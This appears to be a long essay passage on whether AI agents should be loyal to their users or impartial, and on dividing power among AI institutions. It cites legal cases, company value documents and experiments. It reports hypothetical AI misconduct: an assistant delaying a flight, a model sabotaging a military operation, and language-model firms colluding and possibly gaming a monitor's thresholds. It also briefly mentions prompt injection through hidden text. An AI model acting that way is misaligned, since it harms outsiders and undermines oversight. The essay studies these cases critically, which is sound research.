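Loyalty is most at risk when the company that controls the agent also runs the marketplace. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of agent. Platform agents belong to companies such as Google, Amazon or Meta, or to firms that hope to replace them, and act in those companies' interests. Agent advocates are controlled by the user, act only for the user, and ideally run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud.

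The argument starts with the difference between a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, and a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. Today's platforms are go-betweens that take a cut of transactions and set the terms on which buyers and sellers meet. An agent run by a platform would be in the same position, but would also have intimate knowledge of the user. It could steer purchases towards advertisers, choose what news the user sees and stop the user from breaking the platform's rules. Leaving would be difficult, because a new agent would lack what the old one had learned about the user over the years.

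If each side had its own representative, buyers and sellers could deal with each other more directly. They would still need some matchmaking service, but their agents could watch it for cheating and switch to a better one. Kapoor and colleagues make three proposals to bring this about:

- The public should have broad access to computing power and to capable AI models that no platform owns.
- Agents should follow open standards for safety and for interoperability, so that agents and services from different companies can work together.
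- Regulators should prevent platforms from shutting out competitors.

These proposals would reduce the platforms' control over agents, but users would still depend on whoever trained the model. An agent on a farmer's own laptop could be biased towards its developer's products, and the farmer would struggle to detect it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity and the right to send an agent

An agent that advocates for its user is of little use if websites refuse to deal with it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes three principles for deciding when websites may refuse.

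The first is delegation, which means that a user entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. The second is transparency. Platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and show that a user has authorised them. The third is proportional restriction, which allows a platform to restrict agents only in response to concrete risks. The restriction must be suited to its aim and be the mildest measure that would achieve it, and its costs must not outweigh its benefits.

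Preventing fraud, limiting server load and protecting other people's privacy can justify restrictions under these principles. Protecting a platform's market position probably cannot, and Pattison and colleagues doubt that protecting advertising revenue can either, since users may already block adverts. Platforms might object that if they can stop customers from lending accounts to friends, they should be able to stop them from lending accounts to agents. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets something they would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas an AI agent was never a potential customer. The cost of serving agents is a more serious complaint. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single request can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person, which might justify a fee or a rate limit but hardly a ban.

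A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, has brought these questions to court. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. In an October 2025 letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that AI agents were logging in to customers' accounts without telling Amazon, and it sued a few days later. On 9 March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from customers' accounts while the case continued. The court reasoned that the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

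The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out that order on 4 August. Its decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Comet's assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. They also kept the ruling narrow, stating that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

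The ruling was therefore only a limited win for supporters of delegation. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the judges did not address whether Perplexity acted without authorisation, the issue that the delegation principle would settle. The ruling may also cover fewer agents over time. It depended on Comet running on the user's machine, and a contributor to the Harvard JOLT Digest observes that agents are increasingly moving to their providers' servers.

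Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the judges left the ruling in place, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). The case has gone back to the district court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant.

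Pattison and colleagues' principles only partly favour the agents in these disputes. Amazon complains that neither Comet's assistant nor Muse identifies itself. If so, both fail the transparency principle. Amazon has a weaker case on proportion. To show irreparable harm, it argued that the assistant might not find customers the best price or product, and Cooley reports that the judges considered this evidence weak and abstract.

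Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works well for a small restaurant but less well for a dominant platform that customers cannot easily leave. Platform neutrality laws are based on the same reasoning.

### How loyal agents could put a price on harm

Some advocates hope that loyal agents could settle disputes that now go to regulators. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could strike a deal without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. It rarely is, because people have to find one another, negotiate terms and enforce them. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that AI agents could do most of this work very cheaply.

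In one of Krier's examples, a diesel delivery truck might drive down the street of a family whose child has asthma. The family's agent broadcasts a price for entering the street, which reflects how much they want to avoid the fumes. The truck's agent compares what it would have to pay the family and their neighbours with the cost of another route. If the residents ask for $6 in total, the truck takes a detour that costs $4, but pays them and drives through if the detour costs $9. When a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price to clear the way.

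Every agent in this example is partial to its own user. The truck's owner now has to pay for a harm that residents used to bear without compensation, so the truck avoids the street when a detour is cheaper.

Bargaining gets harder when one person can block a deal. Krier imagines a developer who needs the agreement of every homeowner in a neighbourhood, any of whom could hold out for an absurd sum. The proposed solution is a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives a common price if the developer accepts. Krier argues that homeowners have reason to be honest, because exaggerating might prevent the deal and would not increase their payment.

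That seems too optimistic about the homeowner with the highest figure. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000. A common price that satisfies all three must be at least $60,000, so the third owner could push it up by asking for $70,000, at the risk of losing the deal. As a further remedy, Krier proposes charging persistent high bidders a recurring fee in proportion to the price they claim.

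In the second half of the essay, Krier places these bargains under several rules. Someone has to decide whether residents have a right to clean air or drivers have a right to pollute, because whoever starts with the right gets paid. Krier calls this a collective choice, which should start from existing law and change through democratic politics. Courts have to enforce the deals, since the truck company might refuse to pay. The state must also forbid some things no matter how much someone would pay, such as making a devastating pathogen. Within the law, the companies that provide agents set their own terms, and within those terms the agent serves its user.

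Wealth still affects the results. A poor farmer who needs cash might sell a right to clean air cheaply. Krier suggests that equal votes, not payments, should decide matters such as a neighbourhood's character, and that governments could fund basic agents for people who cannot afford one. A basic agent may still lose to an expensive one, and researchers have begun to study this disadvantage in experiments.

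Krier also expects competition to drive out disloyal agents as switching becomes nearly effortless, while Kapoor and colleagues expect switching to become harder than it is now. Much probably depends on whether users who leave an agent can transfer its knowledge of them to a new one.

### Why a trial can have partisan lawyers

People have long accepted that a defence lawyer in an adversarial trial argues only for the defendant. The prosecution has a lawyer too, a neutral judge presides, and both lawyers must follow the same rules, which forbid forging evidence or bribing jurors. Without the judge and the rules, this partisanship would mostly help whichever side had the more ruthless lawyer.

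The water hearing is similar, since every claimant has an agent and the authority's AI favours none of them. Supporters of loyal agents therefore have good reason to want governing AI to be impartial.

The analogy is much weaker where some of these safeguards are missing. The town downstream has no agent at the hearing, so nobody argues for its water. If the farms and the households made a private deal that harmed the hospital, no judge would be present. The hospital could go to court afterwards, but only if it found out about the deal and the deal broke some rule.

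### Staying legal while trampling on social norms

No judge oversees most of daily life, and a loyal agent could behave very badly there without breaking the law. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A man has accidentally booked two dinners for the same evening, one with his wife for their twentieth anniversary and one with the secretary-general, who is flying in for it. His AI assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Russell's remedy is a consequentialist AI, which judges actions by their consequences, including those for other people.

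Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal agent would reflect its user's values and manners, and most users would be appalled to learn that their assistant had delayed a plane for them. Developers could build this regard for others into simple assistants. More advanced ones could let users set how much weight to give other people's interests, above a required minimum, and the most sophisticated could learn that weight from their users' decisions.

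One way to write this down is to have the agent choose the action with the highest value of

*U*(user) + *w* × *U*(others)

where *U* measures how good the action is for the people in brackets and *w* is the weight on everyone else. An agent with a weight of 0 ignores other people, and one with a weight of 1 is fully impartial. Suppose that delaying the plane is worth 50 to the user and costs other people 300. With a weight of 0.1, the total is 50 − 30 = 20, so the agent delays the plane. With a weight of 0.2, the total is 50 − 60 = −10, so it leaves the plane alone.

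A little regard for others may therefore not be enough, and Aguirre and colleagues also want hard ethical limits on the most advanced agents. They concede that bad actors would still misuse loyal agents. An agent that mirrors a callous user will be callous too, so outsiders have to rely on the minimum weight and the hard limits. Neither comes from loyalty to the user, and someone else has to set both.

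None of these authors defends unlimited loyalty. All of them object to an agent that secretly serves someone else, and all would hold agents to some rules that users cannot waive, chiefly the law. Riedl and Desai hold that a principal's authority never overrides the law, and Krier says no agent may help its user break it. Pattison and colleagues would let platforms stop an agent from doing anything that would be illegal for its user. Kapoor and colleagues add common safety standards. Aguirre and colleagues are slightly more flexible, since they would consider letting a self-driving car exceed the speed limit by five miles an hour on the way to a hospital if the user accepts responsibility.

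They differ more over conduct that is legal but inconsiderate. Aguirre and colleagues would require every advanced agent to give other people's interests some weight. Krier would leave this mostly to providers and their customers, who can switch to a competitor if they find an agent too restrictive.

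## The case for the same core values in every role

Someone other than the user has to set the limits on a loyal agent, and in practice the company that trained the model sets most of them. That company usually sells one general model for thousands of jobs. Supporters of a common core want the model to have the same basic values in every job. It would be honest, show some concern for people outside the conversation and refuse to help anyone seize power, whether it was booking a hotel or dividing a district's water. The job would change only its surface behavior, such as its tone, whose case it argues and what it keeps confidential.

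The same ban on lying applies to the farms' agent and the authority's AI, even though the authority's AI has fewer secrets to keep and nobody to argue for. The farms' agent may argue only for the farms and keep quiet about the smallest award they would accept, but it may not claim that they need 700 units when they need 600.

### Why an ordinary assistant might need public values

A slight bias matters more when many people consult the same few models. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that even a modest effect in each conversation could be enormous across hundreds of millions of them. One of their examples is a user who asks how to vote. Suppose 100 million people ask the same assistant about an election, and a slant in its answers changes the vote of one in 500. That would change 200,000 votes, enough to decide a close election, even though the assistant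 made no binding decisions.

This weakens the claim that personal agents have no power over outsiders, because the model behind all of them can have a great deal even if each agent may have very little. But it doesn't follow that the farms' agent should argue for the hospital. If the same model argues for farmers in one dispute and against them in the next, its partiality mostly cancels out. The danger is a slant that every copy shares, such as a preference for one party or for the developer's products.

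People also switch an assistant from one role to another without announcing it. A landlord might ask it to write an advert for a flat, then to haggle with a plumber, then to rank twelve applicants. In the third task, the assistant is helping to make a decision about people who did not choose to use it. If it showed concern for outsiders only in governing roles, it would have to notice that its role had changed, and a landlord who wanted a biased ranking could get around that concern by describing the task as something else.

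Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill and Davidson's paper, describes a similar case in *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026). An executive at OpenAI asks an assistant how to divide computing power among four teams, all lobbying for more. The executive is asking for personal advice, but the answer will affect the teams, which never consulted the assistant.

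In the reply that Forethought recommends, the assistant first asks whether such an important decision should depend on who argues best in a meeting. When the executive insists on an answer, it leans towards giving the alignment team more, and discloses that it is considering benefits to society as well as the company's near-term priorities. The executive dismisses the team's worries and wants help justifying a minimal award. The assistant says that it disagrees, then suggests an honest way to explain the decision.

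Forethought calls this kind of concern a "proactive prosocial drive", meaning a tendency to benefit society that goes beyond refusing harmful requests. Under its draft rules, the assistant should raise such points only when the stakes justify the interruption, do so openly and separately from the question it was asked, and leave the decision to the user. Forethought describes these conclusions as very tentative.

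Disclosing the assistant's lean helps the executive more than it helps the other teams. The assistant could still be impartial, since it favours the alignment team for its work and not for its connections. But it isn't neutral, because people at the company disagree about how much that work matters. If executives at every AI company consult the same model, its lean also slightly shifts the whole industry's priorities towards alignment work.

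Rare crises are another argument for giving every AI system the same core values. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite alert of an American missile launch, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. In 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering, and that year's coup collapsed. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI systems throughout the economy to face decisions of similar importance. They imagine an AI managing logistics for a multinational company that notices someone having DNA samples and laboratory equipment sent from several suppliers to one address. The AI would alert the authorities if it had been trained as a good citizen, but would do nothing if it had been trained only to do its job.

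Nobody would classify that logistics system as a governing AI, so a standard that applied only to governing roles would not cover it. Competition is also unlikely to prepare it for a constitutional crisis. Customers rarely see how a system behaves in one, so companies have little commercial reason to get that behaviour right. MacAskill and Davidson argue that, for the same reason, improving the behaviour would cost a company very little.

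MacAskill and Davidson do not conclude that AI should always act on its own ethical judgement. In another of their scenarios, a model with an admirable character decides that a military operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses its developer of building an ideological weapon, and a competitor's purely obedient model replaces it. In a better version of the story, the model also follows clear rules about when it will help the military, which were developed with both political parties and published in advance. They expect the best world to contain AI systems with many different characters, so they support some shared rules but not one personality for every job.

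### What three companies fix and what customers can change

Three companies have put their models' values in writing. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI (2025) updated its Model Spec in October 2025. Microsoft AI opened a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own MAI models to public consultation on 14 September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

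All three rank the people who give a model instructions. The model's developer comes first, then the business that builds a product on the model (the operator or product developer), and then the user.

| Document | Fixed for every customer | What customers may change | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | A short list of absolute bans, including help with mass-casualty weapons and with illegitimate seizures of extreme power | Operators adjust default behaviour, and users adjust it within the operator's limits | General-access Claude models, but not fully some specialised ones |
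| OpenAI's Model Spec | Top-level rules, including bans on helping with weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance | Developers and users override lower-level rules and defaults | Models behind OpenAI's products and its service for developers |
| Microsoft's draft code | Absolute limits, and no resistance to correction or shutdown | Operator policies, then user preferences, within the code | MAI models, but not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts |

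Anthropic gives Claude only a short list of absolute rules because it prefers to rely on judgement for most of Claude's conduct. Honesty is not formally on the list, but Anthropic wants Claude to treat it almost as strictly and to avoid even white lies. Operators can give Claude a persona or confine it to one subject, but they cannot turn it against its users, for example by having it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

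Anthropic's reason for banning help with power grabs is similar to the worry that officials can resist a cruel government but software might not. Seizing power has traditionally required many people to cooperate. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as in the same position as those people and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI focuses on human control. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that a model must not hide its actions from human auditors, and that any autonomous work must have an agreed stopping point. If finishing a task would seriously violate the code, the model should fail the task. The Ukrainian news report *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026) lists cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and deepfakes among the absolute limits. Microsoft does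 not yet train its models on the draft. The company planned a revised version for late 2026, which would guide development from 2027.

The same value can serve very different jobs. OpenAI warns that a model might obey malicious instructions hidden in a website. Under Microsoft's draft, files, web pages and messages from other AI systems have no authority by default. This rule protects a shopper whose agent visits a dishonest seller. It would also protect the water authority if the hospital's claim form contained hidden text telling the AI to award the hospital everything.

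Political even-handedness is less firmly fixed. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, because it serves people on all sides of political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions, avoid loaded terms and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. Anthropic thus applies a norm of public office to an assistant that may spend most of its time on everyday tasks such as fixing spreadsheets. But operators can change this default, for example to offer debating practice. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue an agenda of their own and makes an objective viewpoint the default, though a user may ask for a persuasive essay on one side. Under Microsoft's ranking, an operator's policy on political topics would outrank a user's preference but not the code.

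Letting customers change the default makes sense for a campaign that wants help with a speech, but it is riskier when the customer is a public body. If the water authority runs its AI on one of these models, the authority is the operator and its engineer is the user. The households are neither, so they have no place in the ranking. They depend on the model's general concern for third parties. Anthropic gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. That is about right for the farms' agent, but not enough for an AI that divides water among all the claimants.

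Anthropic acknowledges that some models it trains for specialised uses do not fully fit its constitution, which does not list them. Since 2025 it has offered models built for American national security agencies. If those are among the exceptions, the common core of values is weakest in the part of government where the state has the most power. Microsoft's code applies to its MAI models in any product, so a ministry that deploys one is covered like any other operator. The code no longer applies if the ministry switches to another company's model, even on Microsoft's servers.

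Publishing a value in a document also doesn't ensure that a model holds it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined such documents and noted that nobody had systematically audited whether models followed them. Hennis advises buyers to treat Microsoft's code as evidence of what the company intends, not as a control.

### Steering an agent within reasonable limits

No document can list every case, so a model with fixed values still needs a way to apply them to situations nobody foresaw. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a method based on contractualism, the family of theories (including Scanlon's test) that judges conduct by what the people affected would agree to. Ideally they would all meet and negotiate, but that usually takes far too much time and effort. A "resource-rational" system approximates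 the agreement they would reach, and spends more effort on it when the stakes are high or the case is unusual.

The approximation that takes the least effort is to follow an existing rule, assuming it records an earlier agreement. The system could also work out what would happen if everyone acted the same way. For harder cases it could simulate a negotiation among the people affected, and for the hardest it could bring real people together.

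Levine and colleagues measure how good an agreement *x* is by multiplying everyone's gains from it:

Δ*u*₁(*x*) × Δ*u*₂(*x*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*)

where Δ*u*₁(*x*) is how much better off the first person is than with no agreement, and so on. The system should choose the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the cost of using it. Because the gains are multiplied, an agreement that leaves one person with almost nothing scores badly even if everyone else does well.

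If each party's gain in the water case is the number of units it receives, capped equal awards give the highest product of gains, at 300 × 300 × 300, or 27 million. Putting the hospital first gives about 26.8 million, and proportional shares give about 23.9 million.

The result depends heavily on what each party would get without an agreement. Suppose the farms could still pump 300 of the 900 units from upstream if talks failed, while the hospital and the households would get nothing. Only what the farms receive above 300 then counts as a gain, so the best split gives them 500 units and the hospital and the households 200 each. The farms get 200 units more than under equal awards, only because they would fare better than the others if talks failed. Barry rejected theories of "justice as mutual advantage" largely because they reward bargaining power in this way. Levine and colleagues recognise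 that a system could aim at other targets, including agreements that nobody could reasonably reject.

They tested the basic idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner, a research collaborator, cannot be reached. In the easy half, following the usual rule gave the right answer. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protected. Models told to follow rules used few words but did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost perfect on both halves but used the most words. Models told to choose a method first were usually accurate and used fewer words than the negotiating models but more than the rule-following ones.

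These results show that a prompt can make a model spend more effort on harder moral cases. They are weaker evidence that simulated bargaining finds the right answer, because Levine and colleagues based their own answer key on what such a bargain would produce.

The same approach limits how far users can steer their agents. Levine and colleagues want personal agents to be "reasonably steerable", meaning that an agent should follow its user's preferences and values, but nobody should be able to direct it to harm others severely or permanently, or to prevent other people's agents from achieving their goals. Read literally, the last condition would stop the farms' agent from doing its job, since every extra unit for the farms leaves less for the households. It makes more sense as a ban on sabotage, such as deleting the households' claim before the authority sees it.

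Simulated agreement is a weaker basis for action for a governing AI than for a personal agent. Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 pm. If everyone affected by a New Year's Eve party has agreed to it, an AI that knows this could justify an exception. Those neighbours actually consented, but a household that receives less water because a model predicted it would agree has not, and it can hardly appeal against a negotiation that never took place. A personal agent may sometimes have to guess what others would accept, but an AI that allocates resources should normally follow a published rule or ask the people affected.

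### How shared values can spread one company's mistakes

If one company's values guide models in every role, its mistakes will appear in every role. Anthropic acknowledges that all copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent errors compound. MacAskill and Davidson also warn that if an AI system seems to encode the values of one company or country, the developer's own government might nationalise it, and other governments might threaten conflict.

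Variety reduces some of these risks but increases others. Suppose three models each have a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a hardship claim. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all three misjudge it is one in a million, and a family can appeal to another model if one rejects its claim. If they share the same flawed values, all three misjudge it 1 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the flaw is a willingness to help with a coup. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one of the three models will help is about 3 per cent. The plotters can try each model in turn and may need only one. In this case, it is safer for every model to have the same firm refusal, provided the refusal is sound.

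A common core is therefore easiest to defend when it is narrow. It should cover conduct that could do enormous damage if even one model engaged in it, and leave questions on which reasonable people disagree to different models and institutions. MacAskill and Davidson's idea of "compromise alignment" could help keep even this narrow core from being controlled by one company. Developers would negotiate the rules in advance with a broad coalition of people who hold power, and ideally let them verify that the models comply. The households in the water district would still need someone in that coalition to represent them.

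### What a common core leaves undecided

A narrow core also gives a judge or an allocator very little guidance. An AI could be honest, considerate and unwilling to help a dictator, and still not know which of the three water rules to apply. Those values wouldn't require it to turn down a case because its supplier has a stake in the result, or to publish its reasons.

Contractualists can answer part of this objection. Levine and colleagues hold that different kinds of AI system may need different principles, and a fair process could produce a separate set for each job, much as Barry's test allows agents to be partial but not an allocator.

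That answer treats the core values as a basis for role-specific duties, not a replacement for them, so it comes close to the case for stricter impartiality. The two positions still differ on where those duties should come from. A developer could train them into the model, or a public body could add them through its instructions, its procedures and the people who check the results. Training may be harder for a customer to undo, but it lets the developer decide what makes a good judge, and it could affect how the model behaves in other jobs. Instructions leave that decision to the public body, but the public body could also change the instructions at any time.

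## The case for dividing power instead of relying on an AI's values

Supporters of divided power would rather not depend on the values of the model, its developer or the public body that uses it. If different bodies make, apply and review the rules, one body can notice and overturn a biased award made by another.

### Montesquieu, Madison and six separate prohibitions

The French jurist Montesquieu gave this theory its best-known form in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He feared that a ruler who both makes and enforces the laws would write oppressive ones and enforce them oppressively. If the same ruler also judges cases, people have nowhere to turn when officials misapply the law. James Madison, a leading author of the US Constitution, wrote in 1788 that gathering all three powers in the same hands "may justly be pronounced the very definition of tyranny". He included elected bodies, so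 his definition would also cover an elected water board that held all three powers.

In another essay, Madison recommended giving each branch of government the means and the motive to resist the others, because he did not count on good people filling the offices. "If men were angels," he wrote, "no government would be necessary." His theory therefore appeals to people who doubt that anyone can verify an AI system's values.

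In *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the separation of powers comprises six prohibitions, because each of three branches must stay out of the work of the other two. Under such a division, the council could write the rule for sharing water, the authority's AI could apply it, and a tribunal could hear appeals.

| Prohibition | What could go wrong without it |
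|---|---|
| The council may not apply the rule | Councillors adopt "hospital first", then decide that a friend's clinic is a hospital |
| The council may not hear appeals | The farms must challenge the rule before the people who wrote it |
| The AI may not write the rule | The AI changes how it counts claims in the middle of a drought |
| The AI may not hear appeals | The hospital asks for a review and gets the same calculation again |
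| The tribunal may not write the rule | Members who prefer equal awards impose them in a case about a broken meter |
| The tribunal may not apply the rule | The tribunal works out every award itself, and nobody is left to hear complaints about its arithmetic |

Sunstein defends all six, but he treats each as dependent on how well particular institutions are likely to perform, not as a logical truth. When a legislature creates a crime, for example, a separate branch decides whom to prosecute, so two bodies must agree before the state acts against anyone. That protects people from an overbearing legislature. But if the second body is lazy or influenced by a private group, it can also block laws that people need. Engineers friendly with the farms could ignore illegal pumping no matter how well the council wrote its limits.

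Separating the bodies is also different from letting them check one another, and the US Constitution does both. The Senate, part of the legislature, tries officials whom the House of Representatives has impeached. Madison read Montesquieu as allowing the branches some control over each other's acts, and the bodies in the water case need that control too. A tribunal that could only publish its disagreement would do little for a hospital whose supply runs out on Friday. The tribunal needs the power to suspend an award, and the council needs the power to order an audit of the AI.

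### AgentCity: agents legislate, software executes, humans adjudicate

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) apply the theory to economies of AI agents that belong to many owners. They worry that such agents will plan, carry out and grade their own work, and that no human will be able to see how. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, the working paper behind the project, Ruan (2026) argues that the remedy is a social contract for agents rather than better alignment of individual models.

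In AgentCity, agents make the working rules. A proposal sets out how to split a job into tasks, with budgets and deadlines, and at least five agents must sponsor it. The agents look at performance data, take a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds. Each agent then ranks all the proposals. The one that beats the most rivals in head-to-head comparisons wins, if 60 per cent of agents vote. Software checks the winner against a constitution that humans wrote and agents cannot change. The proposal then becomes a smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out its own terms.

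Agents next bid for the tasks. Software scores each bid, giving 60 per cent of the weight to the agent's reputation and skills and 40 per cent to price. Before anyone evaluates the work, the agent must submit a tamper-evident record of what it did. The software freezes work that looks abnormal and refers it to humans.

Those humans form a panel of at least five. Every agent can be traced to a human owner, who can lose a deposit if the agent misbehaves. Panel members may not judge cases that involve their own agents. The panel can freeze agents, order penalties and amend the constitution. A strict reader of Sunstein's list would object to the power to amend, since it lets the judges rewrite the highest rules.

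A vote among agents also does little to protect a minority, such as the hospital when the farms and the households both prefer proportional shares. AgentCity's automatic check would not help, because it covers only budgets, the skills a task requires, the separation of the branches and how tasks depend on one another. Humans would have to write the hospital's protection into the constitution in advance.

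Ruan and Zhang published their predictions and the design of their experiment before they had results. In the main experiment, 200 agents share a limited pool of resources and try to complete ten projects of 25 tasks each over 200 rounds. The designers make 60 per cent of the agents cooperative, 25 per cent self-interested and 15 per cent adversarial. They compare four versions of the economy, with ten runs of each:

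- no rules at all
- rules that exist only in the agents' prompts
- rules that smart contracts enforce
- the full system, which adds financial incentives and adjudication

At round 100, Ruan and Zhang introduce three disruptions at once: they add 15 hostile agents, five of which vote as a bloc, remove 20 agents with high reputations, and declare one finished project defective. They predict that the full system will complete more than 80 per cent of its projects and the version without rules fewer than 40 per cent. They would count the first prediction as false if the full system completed fewer than 50 per cent, and the second if the version without rules completed more than 60 per cent.

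The paper reports no results for any of this experiment's 23 predictions, including these, because the runs were still in progress. The separation of powers in AgentCity is so far a detailed proposal, and pilot studies with five agents showed only that the set-up was workable. Even if the experiment succeeded completely, we would learn little about human judges, because it replaces them with a program that follows fixed decision rules.

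### Institutional AI: a public map of states and penalties

A simpler design, the "governance graph" proposed in *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), has been tested. The graph is a public map of the states an agent can be in and the permitted moves between them. In one version, an agent starts as active. A program called the Oracle checks public records, such as prices and quantities, for signs of forbidden behaviour. When it finds some, a second program, the Controller, moves the agent to a warning, then to a fine and then to suspension. Good behaviour moves the agent back. The Controller can make only the moves on the map, and neither program needs access to the model's internal workings.

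The graph relies on penalties where other approaches rely on values. Pierucci and colleagues compare a norm, which only tells an agent what to do, with a rule, which adds an "or else". For collusion between firms, the penalty is large enough if

*p* × *S* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, *S* is the expected cost of that penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns a firm an extra $300 and the Oracle catches it half the time, the penalty must cost at least $600.

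*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, tested the idea in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products and chose how much of each to make. Such firms can collude without exchanging messages if each leaves one product to the other. The researchers used three models in six pairings and ran each condition 90 times. They scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

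| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No governance | 50% | 3.1 |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44% | 3.0 |
| Governance graph with penalties | 6% | 1.8 |

The written ban made no reliable difference. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, their average score was higher with the ban (3.6) than without it (2.9). The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings, but the threat of penalties was seldom enough by itself. The Controller took some action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, each taking between 35 and 100 per cent of a round's profit or a minimum of $200.

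The score may overstate how well the graph works. It measures how much each firm specialises and how much one firm dominates each product, and the Oracle checks for both. Firms could improve their scores by learning to stay just below the Oracle's thresholds, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. Total profits fell by about 16 per cent, which suggests that the firms competed harder, but fines caused some of that drop.

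For the water authority, the most useful finding is that the written ban failed. This suggests that an authority cannot make an AI impartial just by telling it to be, at least when the AI has a strong incentive not to be. The test did not examine values that a developer trains into a model. It also fits the farms' agent better than the authority's AI, because the firms responded to fines after the researchers told them to maximise profit, and an allocator has no profit to lose. The design gives firms several ways to regain good standing, but it has no separate body to hear a firm that thinks the Oracle made a mistake.

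### Chang's three branches for a language model

The same theory can apply to the output of a single chatbot. *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2025) treats the language model as the executive, which produces text. A module called DIKE is the legislature, which sets ethical limits, and another called ERIS is the judiciary, which interprets those limits for a particular culture.

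DIKE first classifies the emotional tone of a text, on a scale that might run from despair to joy. If the tone falls outside the range that administrators allow, DIKE proposes a revision. ERIS then argues against it, partly to prevent excessive censorship. The debate starts at a "contentiousness" of 90 per cent, which falls by a sixth each round, and stops before it would drop below 10 per cent. With Chang's settings, that takes twelve rounds of rebuttal. If the two modules agree, DIKE revises the text; otherwise, human moderators take over.

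One of Chang's examples is a statement that immigrants are "flooding" into a country and "stealing jobs". DIKE's version removes the hostile wording but also adds that immigration brings "both challenges and opportunities", which the original writer did not say and may not have believed. DIKE, the legislature, sets the limits, but by rewriting the text it also does part of the executive's job.

Chang's pilot tests covered much less than the full framework. They used love letters because GPT-4 and Gemini refused to process hate speech. On 24 test letters, DIKE's accuracy in classifying tone was 11.3 percentage points higher than GPT-4's, a difference of about three letters. GPT-4 had produced DIKE's training examples and, along with Gemini and five students, helped set the correct answers. Chang gives no figures for how well ERIS restrains DIKE, so the reported results don't test the separation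 of powers. If both modules run on one underlying model, they may also share its mistakes.

### Why good behaviour does not confer authority

These designs borrow from human government, and nobody knows how much of what they borrow will work for AI. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes seven principles as hypotheses to test. Two of them restate the core of separation of powers: authority should be accountable and open to challenge, and different bodies should handle different functions. The others are that agents should contribute to the common resources they use, that there should be independent points of view, that there should be ways to correct errors, that humans should set the goals, and that institutions should revise their rules as they learn.

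Törnberg would test such principles by giving matched groups of agents different rules and comparing the results. These experiments could show whether agents pursue the goals people set for them but, as Törnberg points out, not whether those goals are legitimate.

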